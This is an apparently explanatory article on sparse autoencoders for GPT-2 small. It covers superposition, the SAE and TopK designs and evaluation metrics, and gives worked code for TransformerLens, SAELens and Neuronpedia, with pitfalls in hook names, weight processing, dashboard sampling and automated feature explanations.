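# Open tools and public sparse autoencoders for studying features in GPT-2

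## GPT-2, its activations and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one to split that activity into parts that a person may be able to interpret. Each part, called a feature, is one direction in a learned dictionary that usually has thousands of entries. Since 2024, free software, ready-trained dictionaries and a public website for browsing features have allowed people outside the large laboratories to do this kind of study. Much of this public material concerns the model GPT-2 small.

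### GPT-2 and the path of one token

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI published in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained all four to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text. The training text, WebText, came from about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models differ in their number of layers and in their dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model.

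| Model | Layers | Dimension | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 124 million |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 1,024 | 355 million |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 1,280 | 774 million |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,558 million |

Older texts say the small model has 117 million parameters. In the notes to its *GPT-2* code repository, OpenAI attributes that figure to an error in its paper.

The text "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". To process the last token, "to", GPT-2 small looks up the token's 768 numbers in a table of 50,257 entries and adds 768 more that encode its position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, then alter it one after another.

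Each layer has two halves. In the attention half, twelve attention heads compare the token with the ones before it and bring information over from them, for instance from "Mary". The MLP half (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and shrinks the result to 768 numbers again. Neither half overwrites the residual stream. Each works on a rescaled copy of it and adds its result to the total:

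x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After layer 11, a final matrix converts the 768 numbers into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the model as a running sum.

A researcher can therefore record three vectors of 768 numbers at every layer. The attention output is what the attention half adds, the MLP output is what the MLP half adds, and the residual stream is everything added so far. A feature in the MLP output of layer 8 is produced by that layer, but a feature in the residual stream at layer 8 may come from any layer before it or from the original token.

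### Why single neurons are hard to read

Most neurons do not stand for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect a single meaning from each of the residual stream's 768 coordinates. A nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, which gives the individual neuron some special status, but nothing comparable singles out these coordinates. One could mix them all with an invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically with quite different coordinates.

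The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In a 768-dimensional space, only 768 directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, since a strong signal along one direction also produces a weak signal along its neighbours. Interference stays low if each property is rare, because few are then present together.

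Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five properties of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers said they did not know how far this carries over to real networks.

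A mixed neuron is also not always proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three options for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so the mixed neuron gives a lower loss even though nothing is in superposition.

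### The sparse autoencoder, written out

If superposition holds and each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, finding that list is a dictionary learning problem, which mathematicians studied well before language models. Exact solutions are computationally infeasible in general. Bricken and colleagues also worried that the stronger classical methods might recover structure that the model itself cannot use. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so the two should be about equally able to recover structure.

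Let x be the activation vector. The standard design has an encoder matrix E, a decoder matrix D and two bias vectors, b and c:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = D f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The vector f holds one activation value per feature, most of them zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. The autoencoder's width is its number of features, and the expansion factor is the width divided by the dimension of x. At an expansion factor of 32 on GPT-2 small, the width is 24,576 and the autoencoder's two matrices hold about 38 million numbers, roughly 30% of the model's parameter count.

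Training adjusts E, D, b and c over many millions of tokens to lower the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations times a constant λ. One would rather penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The L1 penalty is the usable substitute. It needs one safeguard, fixing every decoder column at length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the columns to match, which lowers the penalty and changes nothing else.

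The substitute penalty pushes every active value below its proper size, a problem that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder has to decide which features are active and how strongly. The penalty helps it select the features but distorts its estimates of their strength.

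Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty altogether. Their TopK design keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(E(x − b))

The decoder is unchanged, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The person training the autoencoder sets the number of active features, k, directly, whereas the older design requires trying values of λ until one gives a suitable number. Every token gets the same k, however simple or complicated its context. A variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number of active features over a batch of tokens, so the number can vary between tokens.

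An example with three numbers instead of 768 illustrates both designs. Let x = (5, 2, 4), let b be zero, and let the dictionary have six features. Suppose each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction, so the encoder first takes the dot product of x with each direction.

| Feature | Direction | Product with x | Activation, TopK (k = 2) | Activation, ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
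| 2 | (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | (2/3, −1/3, −2/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps features 1 and 2. Six times the direction of feature 1 is (4, 4, 2), three times the direction of feature 2 is (1, −2, 2), and their sum is exactly x, (5, 2, 4). Reconstructions of real activations are never this exact. In the ReLU column, the encoder bias c is −0.5 for features 1 and 2 and −2 for the others, which sets features 3 to 6 to zero. The reconstruction is (4.5, 2, 3.5), with a squared error of 0.5. Training would lead to this less accurate reconstruction because its loss is lower. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.5 + 8 = 8.5 for the shrunken reconstruction and 0 + 9 = 9 for the exact one.

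A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but its encoder takes the input to an MLP layer and its decoder predicts the layer's output, so the loss compares x̂ with MLP(x). With an SAE on the MLP output, a researcher can see which features the layer wrote. A transcoder stands in for the layer's whole computation, so the researcher can trace an output back to features of the input. A low error means that the transcoder's outputs resemble the layer's on the test text, but the layer may compute them differently.

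### How to tell a good dictionary from a bad one

Much of the argument over public dictionaries turns on a handful of numbers, each with a blind spot.

Width counts all the entries in the dictionary, whether or not they are useful. Some are dead features, which never or almost never activate. The threshold is a convention. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures they found that up to 90% of features were dead. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024), Joseph Bloom also warns of features that activate on more than one token in a hundred, or even one in ten. These features help the reconstruction a great deal but seem mostly uninterpretable.

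L0 is the average number of features active per token, which is 2 in the example above. A low L0 means a person has fewer features to inspect for each token, but those features may not be the right ones. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token, which could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by keeping a separate entry for each, but would explain nothing.

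The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average in the example were (2, 2, 1), the squared distance from x would be 18, and the ReLU reconstruction would leave 0.5/18, about 3%, unexplained. Published tables often give variance explained, which is 1 − FVU. Wider dictionaries can reach a low FVU more easily, so comparing FVU across widths is not quite fair. FVU also counts all error equally, whether or not the model uses the missing part of the activation.

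Spliced loss is meant to detect that. It measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation partway through. Spliced loss and unexplained variance can rank SAEs differently. In Bloom's figures, the layer 3 SAE leaves 3% of the variance unexplained and has a spliced loss of 3.48, while the layer 8 SAE leaves more than 7% unexplained but has a lower spliced loss of 3.45. The unmodified model has a loss of 3.3.

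Some papers convert spliced loss into "loss recovered", a percentage where 0% is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues report 98.2% on this scale for their largest SAE, trained on GPT-4. Yet with that SAE spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Raw spliced loss is the better guide, though it also doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret the features.

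A better score also does not guarantee that another training run would find the same features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 small. At one width, increasing k from 32 to 128 raised the variance explained from 0.89 to 0.94 and cut the number of dead features from 27 to none, but it lowered a score for agreement between training runs from 0.83 to 0.71.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure but found none, so they relied partly on inspecting features by eye. Inspection can also mislead. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" got a high score from an automated grader, because it covered every case where the feature fired and the grader hardly penalised false positives.

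### Why GPT-2 small, and what comes with a shared dictionary

Bloom said he chose GPT-2 small because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively. He acknowledged that it was not a very capable model and called it a "prototypical object of study". Researchers also use it because it is small enough to run on modest hardware and its weights are free to download. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page showed about 10 million downloads in one month of 2026, though most were probably unrelated to interpretability.

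The earlier work on GPT-2 matters at least as much. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the task in the John and Mary sentence, known as indirect object identification, and traced GPT-2 small's handling of it to 26 attention heads in seven classes. They tested this account by intervening on the model's components, and acknowledged gaps in it. Anyone who trains an SAE on this model can compare the SAE's features with the mechanism they described. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looked for features associated with the model's mistakes, on a run where it answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly. Each study makes GPT-2 small more convenient to work on, but does not make it representative of newer and larger models.

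Researchers who download a trained SAE avoid training their own, but they also inherit its makers' decisions. Bloom trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, with an expansion factor of 32. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues chose layer 8 because they expected a layer near the end to be rich in features without being devoted entirely to predicting the next token, and they trained on passages of 64 tokens. OpenAI never released WebText, GPT-2's training data, so SAE makers have also had to choose a substitute. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds can learn substantially different features. When many people study GPT-2 small through the same few SAEs, some of their findings may therefore reflect how those SAEs were trained rather than the model itself.

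## How TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia work together

Anyone can look at Bloom's features with three free projects. TransformerLens is a Python library that runs a language model and gives access to its intermediate activations. SAELens, also a Python library, trains SAEs and loads ones that others have trained. Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each feature of many public dictionaries. The example below uses all three on the John and Mary sentence, with Bloom's SAE for the residual stream at layer 8.

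### From a prompt to a feature

The user first loads GPT-2 small and records its activations:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE, HookedSAETransformer

model = HookedSAETransformer.from_pretrained_no_processing("gpt2")
tokens = model.to_tokens(
    "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)
x = cache["blocks.8.hook_resid_pre"]
```

`HookedSAETransformer` is SAELens' extension of `HookedTransformer`, the model class in TransformerLens. TransformerLens adds a start-of-text marker before the sentence's 14 tokens, so `tokens` has the shape (1, 15), for one text and 15 positions. `logits` contains the model's scores for the next token at every position and has the shape (1, 15, 50257). Hook points are named places in the model where the software can read or change activations, and the cache stores the activation at each one. The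 activation in the last line has the shape (1, 15, 768), one residual stream vector per position.

Next the user loads the SAE and encodes those vectors:

```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release="gpt2-small-res-jb",
                          sae_id="blocks.8.hook_resid_pre")
f = sae.encode(x)
x_hat = sae.decode(f)
values, features = f[0, -1].topk(10)
```

`f` has the shape (1, 15, 24576), with one activation value per feature and position, and `x_hat`, the reconstruction, has the same shape as `x`. The last line selects the ten strongest features at the final token, "to". In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom reports an average of about 65 active features per token for this SAE, so more than 99.7% of the values in `f` should be zero. Older code, such as the snippet on the page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, unpacks three values from `SAE.from_pretrained`.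 In version 6 of SAELens, the call returns only the SAE, so the older code raises an error.

In GPT-2, the start-of-text marker has a far larger activation than ordinary tokens, so including it can distort an average over positions. One example in SAELens' *Usage Guide* leaves out the first position when computing L0, and Neuronpedia has a button that hides the marker in search results.

To find out what the strongest feature might represent, the user looks it up on Neuronpedia. Each feature has an identifier made of the model, the SAE and the feature's index. Feature 2995 of this SAE is `gpt2-small@8-res-jb:2995`, where "res" means residual stream and "jb" means Joseph Bloom. Its page, called the feature dashboard, shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, a histogram of its activation values, the output tokens it promotes and suppresses, and usually a short explanation written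 by a language model. A user who does not program can instead type the sentence into the website and search for the features it activates.

The dashboard suggests what the feature responds to. To learn whether the model uses it, the user can switch the feature off (ablation) and run the sentence again:

```python
i = features[0].item()
sae.use_error_term = True

def ablate(acts, hook):
    acts[:, :, i] = 0.0
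    return acts

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks_with_saes(
    tokens, saes=[sae],
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_resid_pre.hook_sae_acts_post", ablate)])
```

`new_logits` has the same shape as `logits`, so the user can compare the two scores for "Mary" at the last position. If the score is lower in `new_logits`, the feature contributed to the prediction of "Mary".

The line about the error term is easy to leave out. With it, SAELens adds the reconstruction error, x − x̂, back to the SAE's output. If the user changes no feature, the model receives exactly x and behaves normally. If the user sets feature i to zero, the model receives

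x − fᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its decoder direction, so the feature's contribution is the only thing missing. Without the error term, the model receives x̂ − fᵢ dᵢ, and any change in its output combines the effect of the ablation with that of an imperfect reconstruction. The same guide has an example for nnsight, another library for reading and changing activations, that zeroes the strongest features and writes the bare reconstruction back into the model. Someone who copies it for an experiment should add the error back, or at least compare the result with a run that uses the reconstruction and ablates nothing.

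Steering works the same way, with a high value in place of zero. Setting the activation to 50 adds (50 − fᵢ) dᵢ to the residual stream. The dashboard's histogram helps in choosing the value, because one far above the feature's normal maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Neuronpedia also offers steering in the browser, with settings for strength, temperature and random seed. Steering with some features has little effect, even when their dashboards look clear. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) links this to a feature's connections with later parts of the model, which a list of activating texts does not show.

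### Several names for one vector

TransformerLens calls the model's layers "blocks". Its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* defines `hook_resid_pre` as the residual stream entering a block and `hook_resid_post` as the stream leaving it. The vector at `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` is therefore the output of block 7.

| Where the user meets it | Name for the same vector |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens, older names | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` or `blocks.7.hook_resid_post` |
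| TransformerLens 3, new names | `blocks.8.hook_in` or `blocks.7.hook_out` |
| Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 | output of the module `transformer.h.7` |
| Neuronpedia | dictionary `8-res-jb` |

A paper that reports on "layer 8" may mean this vector or the one at `blocks.8.hook_resid_post`, which comes after the block's attention and MLP. Both have 768 numbers, so the software raises no error if someone feeds the wrong one to an SAE. The results will often look sensible too, because neighbouring layers are similar. Two researchers who both say they studied layer 8 can end up comparing features from different points in the model.

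The Hugging Face names make this mistake particularly easy. The SAELens guide shows how to use an SAE without TransformerLens by recording the output of a model's layer 12 and passing it to a layer 12 SAE. The example is correct for the Gemma SAE it loads, which Google trained on the output of that layer. A user who adapts the code to Bloom's layer 8 SAE and changes only the number will record the output of block 8, one block too late. Within TransformerLens, the safest course is to take the name from the SAE itself, which carries it as metadata:

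```python
x = cache[sae.cfg.metadata.hook_name]
```

The TransformerLens 3 documentation is inconsistent about when the old names work. According to the migration guide, they are available from the start, but according to *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, they appear only after the user switches that mode on. The page on model structure also lists `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention output. These are x′ and attention(x) from the first section, two different vectors of the same length. Anyone with an SAE trained on attention outputs should check which one the software returns, for example by adding it to the block's input and comparing the sum with the stream before the MLP half.

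### Loading the model can change the SAE's input

For most of its history, TransformerLens has altered a model's weights while loading it. The changes simplify some kinds of analysis and preserve the model's predictions, but they alter its internal activations, so an SAE trained on one version of those activations may not work properly on another.

| Setting | Change to the weights | Activations it alters |
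|---|---|---|
| `fold_ln` | Moves the scale and bias of each LayerNorm into the matrix that follows | Inputs to the attention and MLP halves |
| `center_writing_weights` | Removes the average from everything that adds to the residual stream | Residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs |
| `center_unembed` | Removes the average from the final matrix | Next-token scores, all by the same amount at a given position |
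| `fold_value_biases` | Moves a bias from inside attention to its output | Activations inside the attention heads |

LayerNorm is the rescaling step that comes before each half of a layer and before the final matrix. It subtracts the average m of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale g and bias β:

LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − m)/s + β

Since a matrix W always follows, `fold_ln` can multiply g and β into W beforehand and get the same result. This does not change the residual stream, so it does not affect the input of Bloom's SAEs, but it would affect a transcoder that reads the normalised input of an MLP layer.

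Centring, the second row of the table, does affect them. For example, a residual stream with three numbers, x = (6, 3, 0), has an average of 3, so the centred vector is (3, 0, −3). Centring doesn't change GPT-2's output, because the model reads the stream only through LayerNorm, which subtracts the average anyway. Before the learned scale and bias, LayerNorm turns both vectors into (1.22, 0, −1.22).

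An SAE reads the stream before LayerNorm, so for the SAE the two vectors are different inputs. Here are two features from the six-feature dictionary in the first section, this time with an encoder bias of −2 for both:

| Feature | Direction | Product with (6, 3, 0) | Activation | Product with (3, 0, −3) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (2/3, −1/3, −2/3) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

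Feature 1 is the stronger with the raw vector, but centring the vector turns it off and doubles feature 3. In general, the product for each feature shifts by m times the sum of the numbers in its encoder row. The language model's predictions are identical in both cases, so checking them would not reveal the problem. An SAE trained on centred vectors will not necessarily ignore a nonzero average, because the average was zero throughout training and the encoder never learned how to respond to any other value.

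The default has recently changed. As Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced on 17 April 2026, the library now recommends a new way of loading models, TransformerBridge. Earlier versions rebuilt every model inside TransformerLens. The bridge wraps the Hugging Face version of the model and keeps its raw weights, whereas the old loader, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, applied `fold_ln`, `center_writing_weights` and `center_unembed` unless the user turned them off. To get the old numbers back, the user has to ask for them:

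```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
bridge.enable_compatibility_mode()   # leave out to keep raw weights
```

The same prompt and hook name can therefore give different activations in an old notebook and a new one. By default, compatibility mode rewrites the weights in place, and reloading the model is the only way to undo this. The developers warn against calling it twice. With `no_processing=True`, it supplies the old hook names without changing the weights.

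TransformerLens recommends compatibility mode rather than raw weights for direct logit attribution, which multiplies a vector in the residual stream by the final matrix to see which tokens the vector promotes. Without `fold_ln`, that matrix lacks the scale of the last LayerNorm, and the attributions come out wrong. A user might therefore want raw activations for the SAE and folded weights to compute which tokens its features promote. One solution is to keep two copies of GPT-2 small, which takes little memory. Another is to fold LayerNorm and skip the centring, since folding does not change the residual stream.

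The SAELens guide now recommends loading models with raw weights, using `from_pretrained_no_processing`, because most SAEs were trained on raw activations and the older loader "may break your SAE". For training a new SAE, SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* says it is "often best" to turn off `center_writing_weights`. SAELens also has a class that works with TransformerBridge, but the guide still labels it a beta and recommends `HookedSAETransformer` for GPT-2.

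The general advice covers "most SAEs" without specifying which GPT-2 dictionaries are exceptions. OpenAI's are not, since OpenAI's own example loads GPT-2 with `center_writing_weights=False`. Bloom's are less clear, because the SAELens guide does not document how he loaded the model. He published his SAEs in early 2024, when TransformerLens centred by default, so they may well need centred activations. If they do, the general advice, which the code above follows, is wrong for them.

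A user can settle this by running a few hundred passages of 128 tokens through the SAE with each loader and comparing the results with Bloom's published figures for layer 8. Those figures are an L0 of 65.47, 92.57% of the variance explained and a spliced loss of 3.45. The test should show which loader comes closer, provided the passages resemble the text he used. For a single feature, the user can also type a sentence into the test field on its Neuronpedia dashboard and compare the activations with those computed locally. If they agree, the user's hook point, loader and SAE match the website's, though both setups could have the same mistake.

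### How much text is behind a dashboard

Neuronpedia's dashboards for Bloom's SAEs come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each. (The SAEs also have 24,576 features, but the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.) The prompts come from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Together they make

24,576 × 128 = 3,145,728 tokens

which is a lot of text for a common feature and very little for a rare one.

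| How often the feature fires | Expected firings in the sample | Chance of none at all |
|---|---|---|
| Once per thousand tokens | 3,146 | practically zero |
| Once per million tokens | 3.1 | 4% |
| Once per ten million tokens | 0.3 | 73% |

The last column assumes that firings are independent, but they tend to cluster, since a text that mentions a rare subject once often mentions it again. Clustering makes an empty dashboard more likely, so an empty dashboard is weak evidence that a feature is dead. The threshold Gao and colleagues use is about three times the size of this sample.

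A reader can generalise very little from three examples. If all three come from news stories about one court case, the feature might respond to that case, to courts, or to a turn of phrase that the stories share. The dashboard's density figure, the share of tokens on which the feature fires, is just as unreliable when the feature has fired only three times, because one firing more or less changes it by a third. The figure is also not quite comparable between dictionaries, because Neuronpedia used 50% more prompts (36,864) for one of Google's Gemma dictionaries.

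Common features have the opposite problem. Feature 20150 of the layer 8 dictionary has a density of 0.969% on Neuronpedia, or about 30,000 firings in the sample. Fifty examples would be less than 0.2% of them, and a dashboard puts the strongest first. Weak activations are far more numerous and may occur in quite different texts. Lin and Bloom, who run the site, acknowledged in *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* (2024) that the strongest examples can mislead, and gave this as the reason for the test field, where users can enter their own text to see whether the feature activates.

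The test field is most useful for trying to disprove an interpretation. If a feature seems to respond to cats, sentences about kittens and lions should activate it, and words such as "catalogue" should not. One can try both in the test field, since the strongest examples alone don't show whether either prediction holds.

### Automated explanations and their scores

Each of the twelve layers has 24,576 feature dashboards, too many for people to read, so a language model writes most of the explanations. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes how the site gives a feature's strongest activations to a model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 and prompts it to say what the feature is about. Most of the explanations for Bloom's SAEs use a method that OpenAI first developed for neurons, in which the model receives each text as a list of tokens and their activation values.

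Some explanations also have a score of up to 100. To compute it, a language model receives the explanation and a text without the activation values in a second call, and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. The score measures how well the predictions follow the real values, normally by their correlation. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. Predictions of 0, 0, 10 and 0 have a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. If the explanation is too broad and leads to predictions of 0, 10, 10 and 0, the correlation falls to 0.58.

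That penalty only applies if the test texts include a token that fits the explanation but does not activate the feature. Texts chosen for strongly activating the feature may contain few such tokens, which is how the "stop" explanation described by Gao and colleagues could get a high score. A score is also an average over particular texts, using a particular grader, and a score of 80 does not mean that the explanation is right 80% of the time.

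Results vary across the Neuronpedia dashboards for Bloom's dictionaries. The evidence for feature 2995 at layer 8 is about as good as a dashboard can provide. Its explanation, "structured data formats or code snippets", has a score of 89, and a different model had earlier produced a similar explanation. The tokens the feature promotes are nearly all closing braces, which fits. The feature fires on 0.069% of tokens, so the sample contains about 2,200 cases.

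Feature 16899 at layer 10 is harder to judge. Two models explain it as mentions of cats, but the tokens it promotes most, as listed on Neuronpedia, include "aclysm", "heter", "apult", "alogue" and "hedral". Adding "cat" to the front of these gives cataclysm, catheter, catapult, catalogue and cathedral, so the feature appears to promote endings for words that start with "cat". The explanation may still be true, since the feature may well be active on sentences about cats. It describes the texts that activate the feature, while the token list describes the feature's direct effect on the output. Someone who read only the explanation and steered with the feature to get text about cats might not get it.

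For feature 20150, the common one at layer 8, one model generated the explanation "sentences indicating possession or ownership" and another generated "expressions of hope and positivity", which scored 63. The feature promotes full stops, exclamation marks and other punctuation. Perhaps it fires towards the end of sentences, and both explanations describe the subject of a few examples instead of that pattern. Another feature on Neuronpedia has the explanations "numeric values in a specific range" and "specific proper nouns, particularly names and locations", the second of which scored 66. A score in the sixties therefore doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

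Language models sometimes fail to explain a feature. According to Neuronpedia's page for feature 20624, GPT-3.5 Turbo found no consistent theme in the feature's activations. GPT-4o mini explained the same feature as "specific phrases or references to entities associated with style or behavior in various contexts", but this description could apply to almost any text.

These individual cases are weak evidence of how often explanations fail, but there is some evidence of a systematic problem. Jakob Hansen, who wrote a notebook for exploring the structure of SAE dictionaries, found a large group of "previous token" features in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small and reported that the automated explanations for them were mostly wrong. These features respond to the token before the current one, so the tokens with high activations may have nothing in common, and the pattern is visible only in the tokens that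 precede them. An explainer that receives tokens paired with their own activations is likely to miss it.

Many of the explanations for GPT-2 features are also old, generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The dashboards now let users request a new one from Claude Haiku 4.5. A better model may well find patterns that the older ones missed, but it would still be working from the strongest activations in the same three million tokens, so it could not find cases that are missing from that sample.

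### How the three projects developed

Neel Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens in 2022 as EasyTransformer. Wang and colleagues used a version of it to study the John and Mary task, and Nanda renamed the library soon afterwards. Its maintainers have changed several times. Bryce Meyer took over in April 2024 after a conversation with Bloom, and Jonah Larson followed in February 2026.

TransformerLens had its own support for SAEs for a few weeks in 2024. Contributors added `HookedSAETransformer` that spring, but Meyer announced in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he had removed the SAE code at the last minute, and he directed users to Bloom's SAELens. The class has been part of SAELens ever since. SAELens lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as its authors. Its SAEs no longer depend on TransformerLens and accept activations from any source, as long as the vectors have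 the right length. This makes SAELens more widely useful, but users are responsible for taking activations from the right place and processing them correctly.

Further changes are likely to affect old GPT-2 notebooks. Larson intends to remove `HookedTransformer` in the next major version, though he has not made the decision official. The old hook names may also be removed. Much of the published code for Bloom's SAEs relies on both.

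Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on GPT-2 small's neurons, using data and code from OpenAI. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how it then became a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin concluded that the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, with Bloom's guidance, he closed it and rebuilt the site for researchers working with SAEs. Bloom's residual stream features were among the first to receive automatic explanations on the new site.

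In March 2025 Lin released Neuronpedia's code and more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and other directions, over 50 million explanations and over 3 billion activations. Anyone can now run a private copy with their own SAEs, or download explanations in bulk to check them against other texts.

SAEs are now one part of Neuronpedia's larger collection of tools. Its *Introduction* lists tools for steering, for tracing the steps a model takes towards an answer, and for browsing more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. In May 2026, Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English sentences. In July, it added the Jacobian Lens, which lists the concepts that activations represent at each token. In August, it released interp-engine, the software that now runs the models behind the site, according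 to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*.

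## The dictionaries published for GPT-2 and how each was trained

Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists six sets of SAEs that appeared between December 2023 and July 2024. OpenAI made two of them, Joseph Bloom made two, and Connor Kissane and colleagues made one for the attention layers. Apollo Research made the sixth using a different training objective, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Outside that list, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders for *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and the Hugging Face user jacobcd52 uploaded SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP outputs.

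| Maker | Date | Hook points | Layers | Width | Design | Training text | Tokens | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dec 2023 | MLP | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| Bloom | Feb 2024 | `hook_resid_pre` | 0–11 | 24,576 | ReLU, L1 | OpenWebText | 300 million | 128 |
| Kissane and colleagues | Mar 2024 | Attention outputs | 0–11 | — | ReLU, L1 | — | — | — |
| Braun and colleagues | May 2024 | `hook_resid_pre` | 2, 6, 10 | 46,080 | ReLU, L1, three objectives | OpenWebText | 410 million | 1,024 |
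| OpenAI | June 2024 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | 0–11 | 32,768 or 131,072 | TopK | OpenWebText (uncertain) | — | 64 |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | June 2024 | MLP input to MLP output | 0–11 | — | Transcoder, ReLU, L1 | OpenWebText | — | — |
| Bloom | July 2024 | Residual stream | 8 | Several | — | — | — | — |
| jacobcd52 | — | `hook_resid_pre`, `hook_mlp_out` | 0–11 | — | — | OpenWebText | 1 billion | — |

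The eight sets in the table are not fully independent. Neel Nanda, who wrote the first version of TransformerLens, was one of Bloom's two mentors and co-authored both Kissane's work and the transcoder paper, and jacobcd52 trained with Nanda's code. OpenWebText is the only training text listed in the table. A second set used to check a finding will usually differ in layer, width or design, but it was probably trained on the same kind of text.

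### Bloom's residual-stream set

Bloom trained twelve SAEs, one on the residual stream entering each block. His download page, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, lists the same settings for all twelve: an expansion factor of 32, an L1 coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 300 million tokens of OpenWebText. That is about 2.3 million passages of 128 tokens each. A feature that fires once per million tokens would fire about 300 times in training, but only about 3 times in the sample used to make its dashboard.

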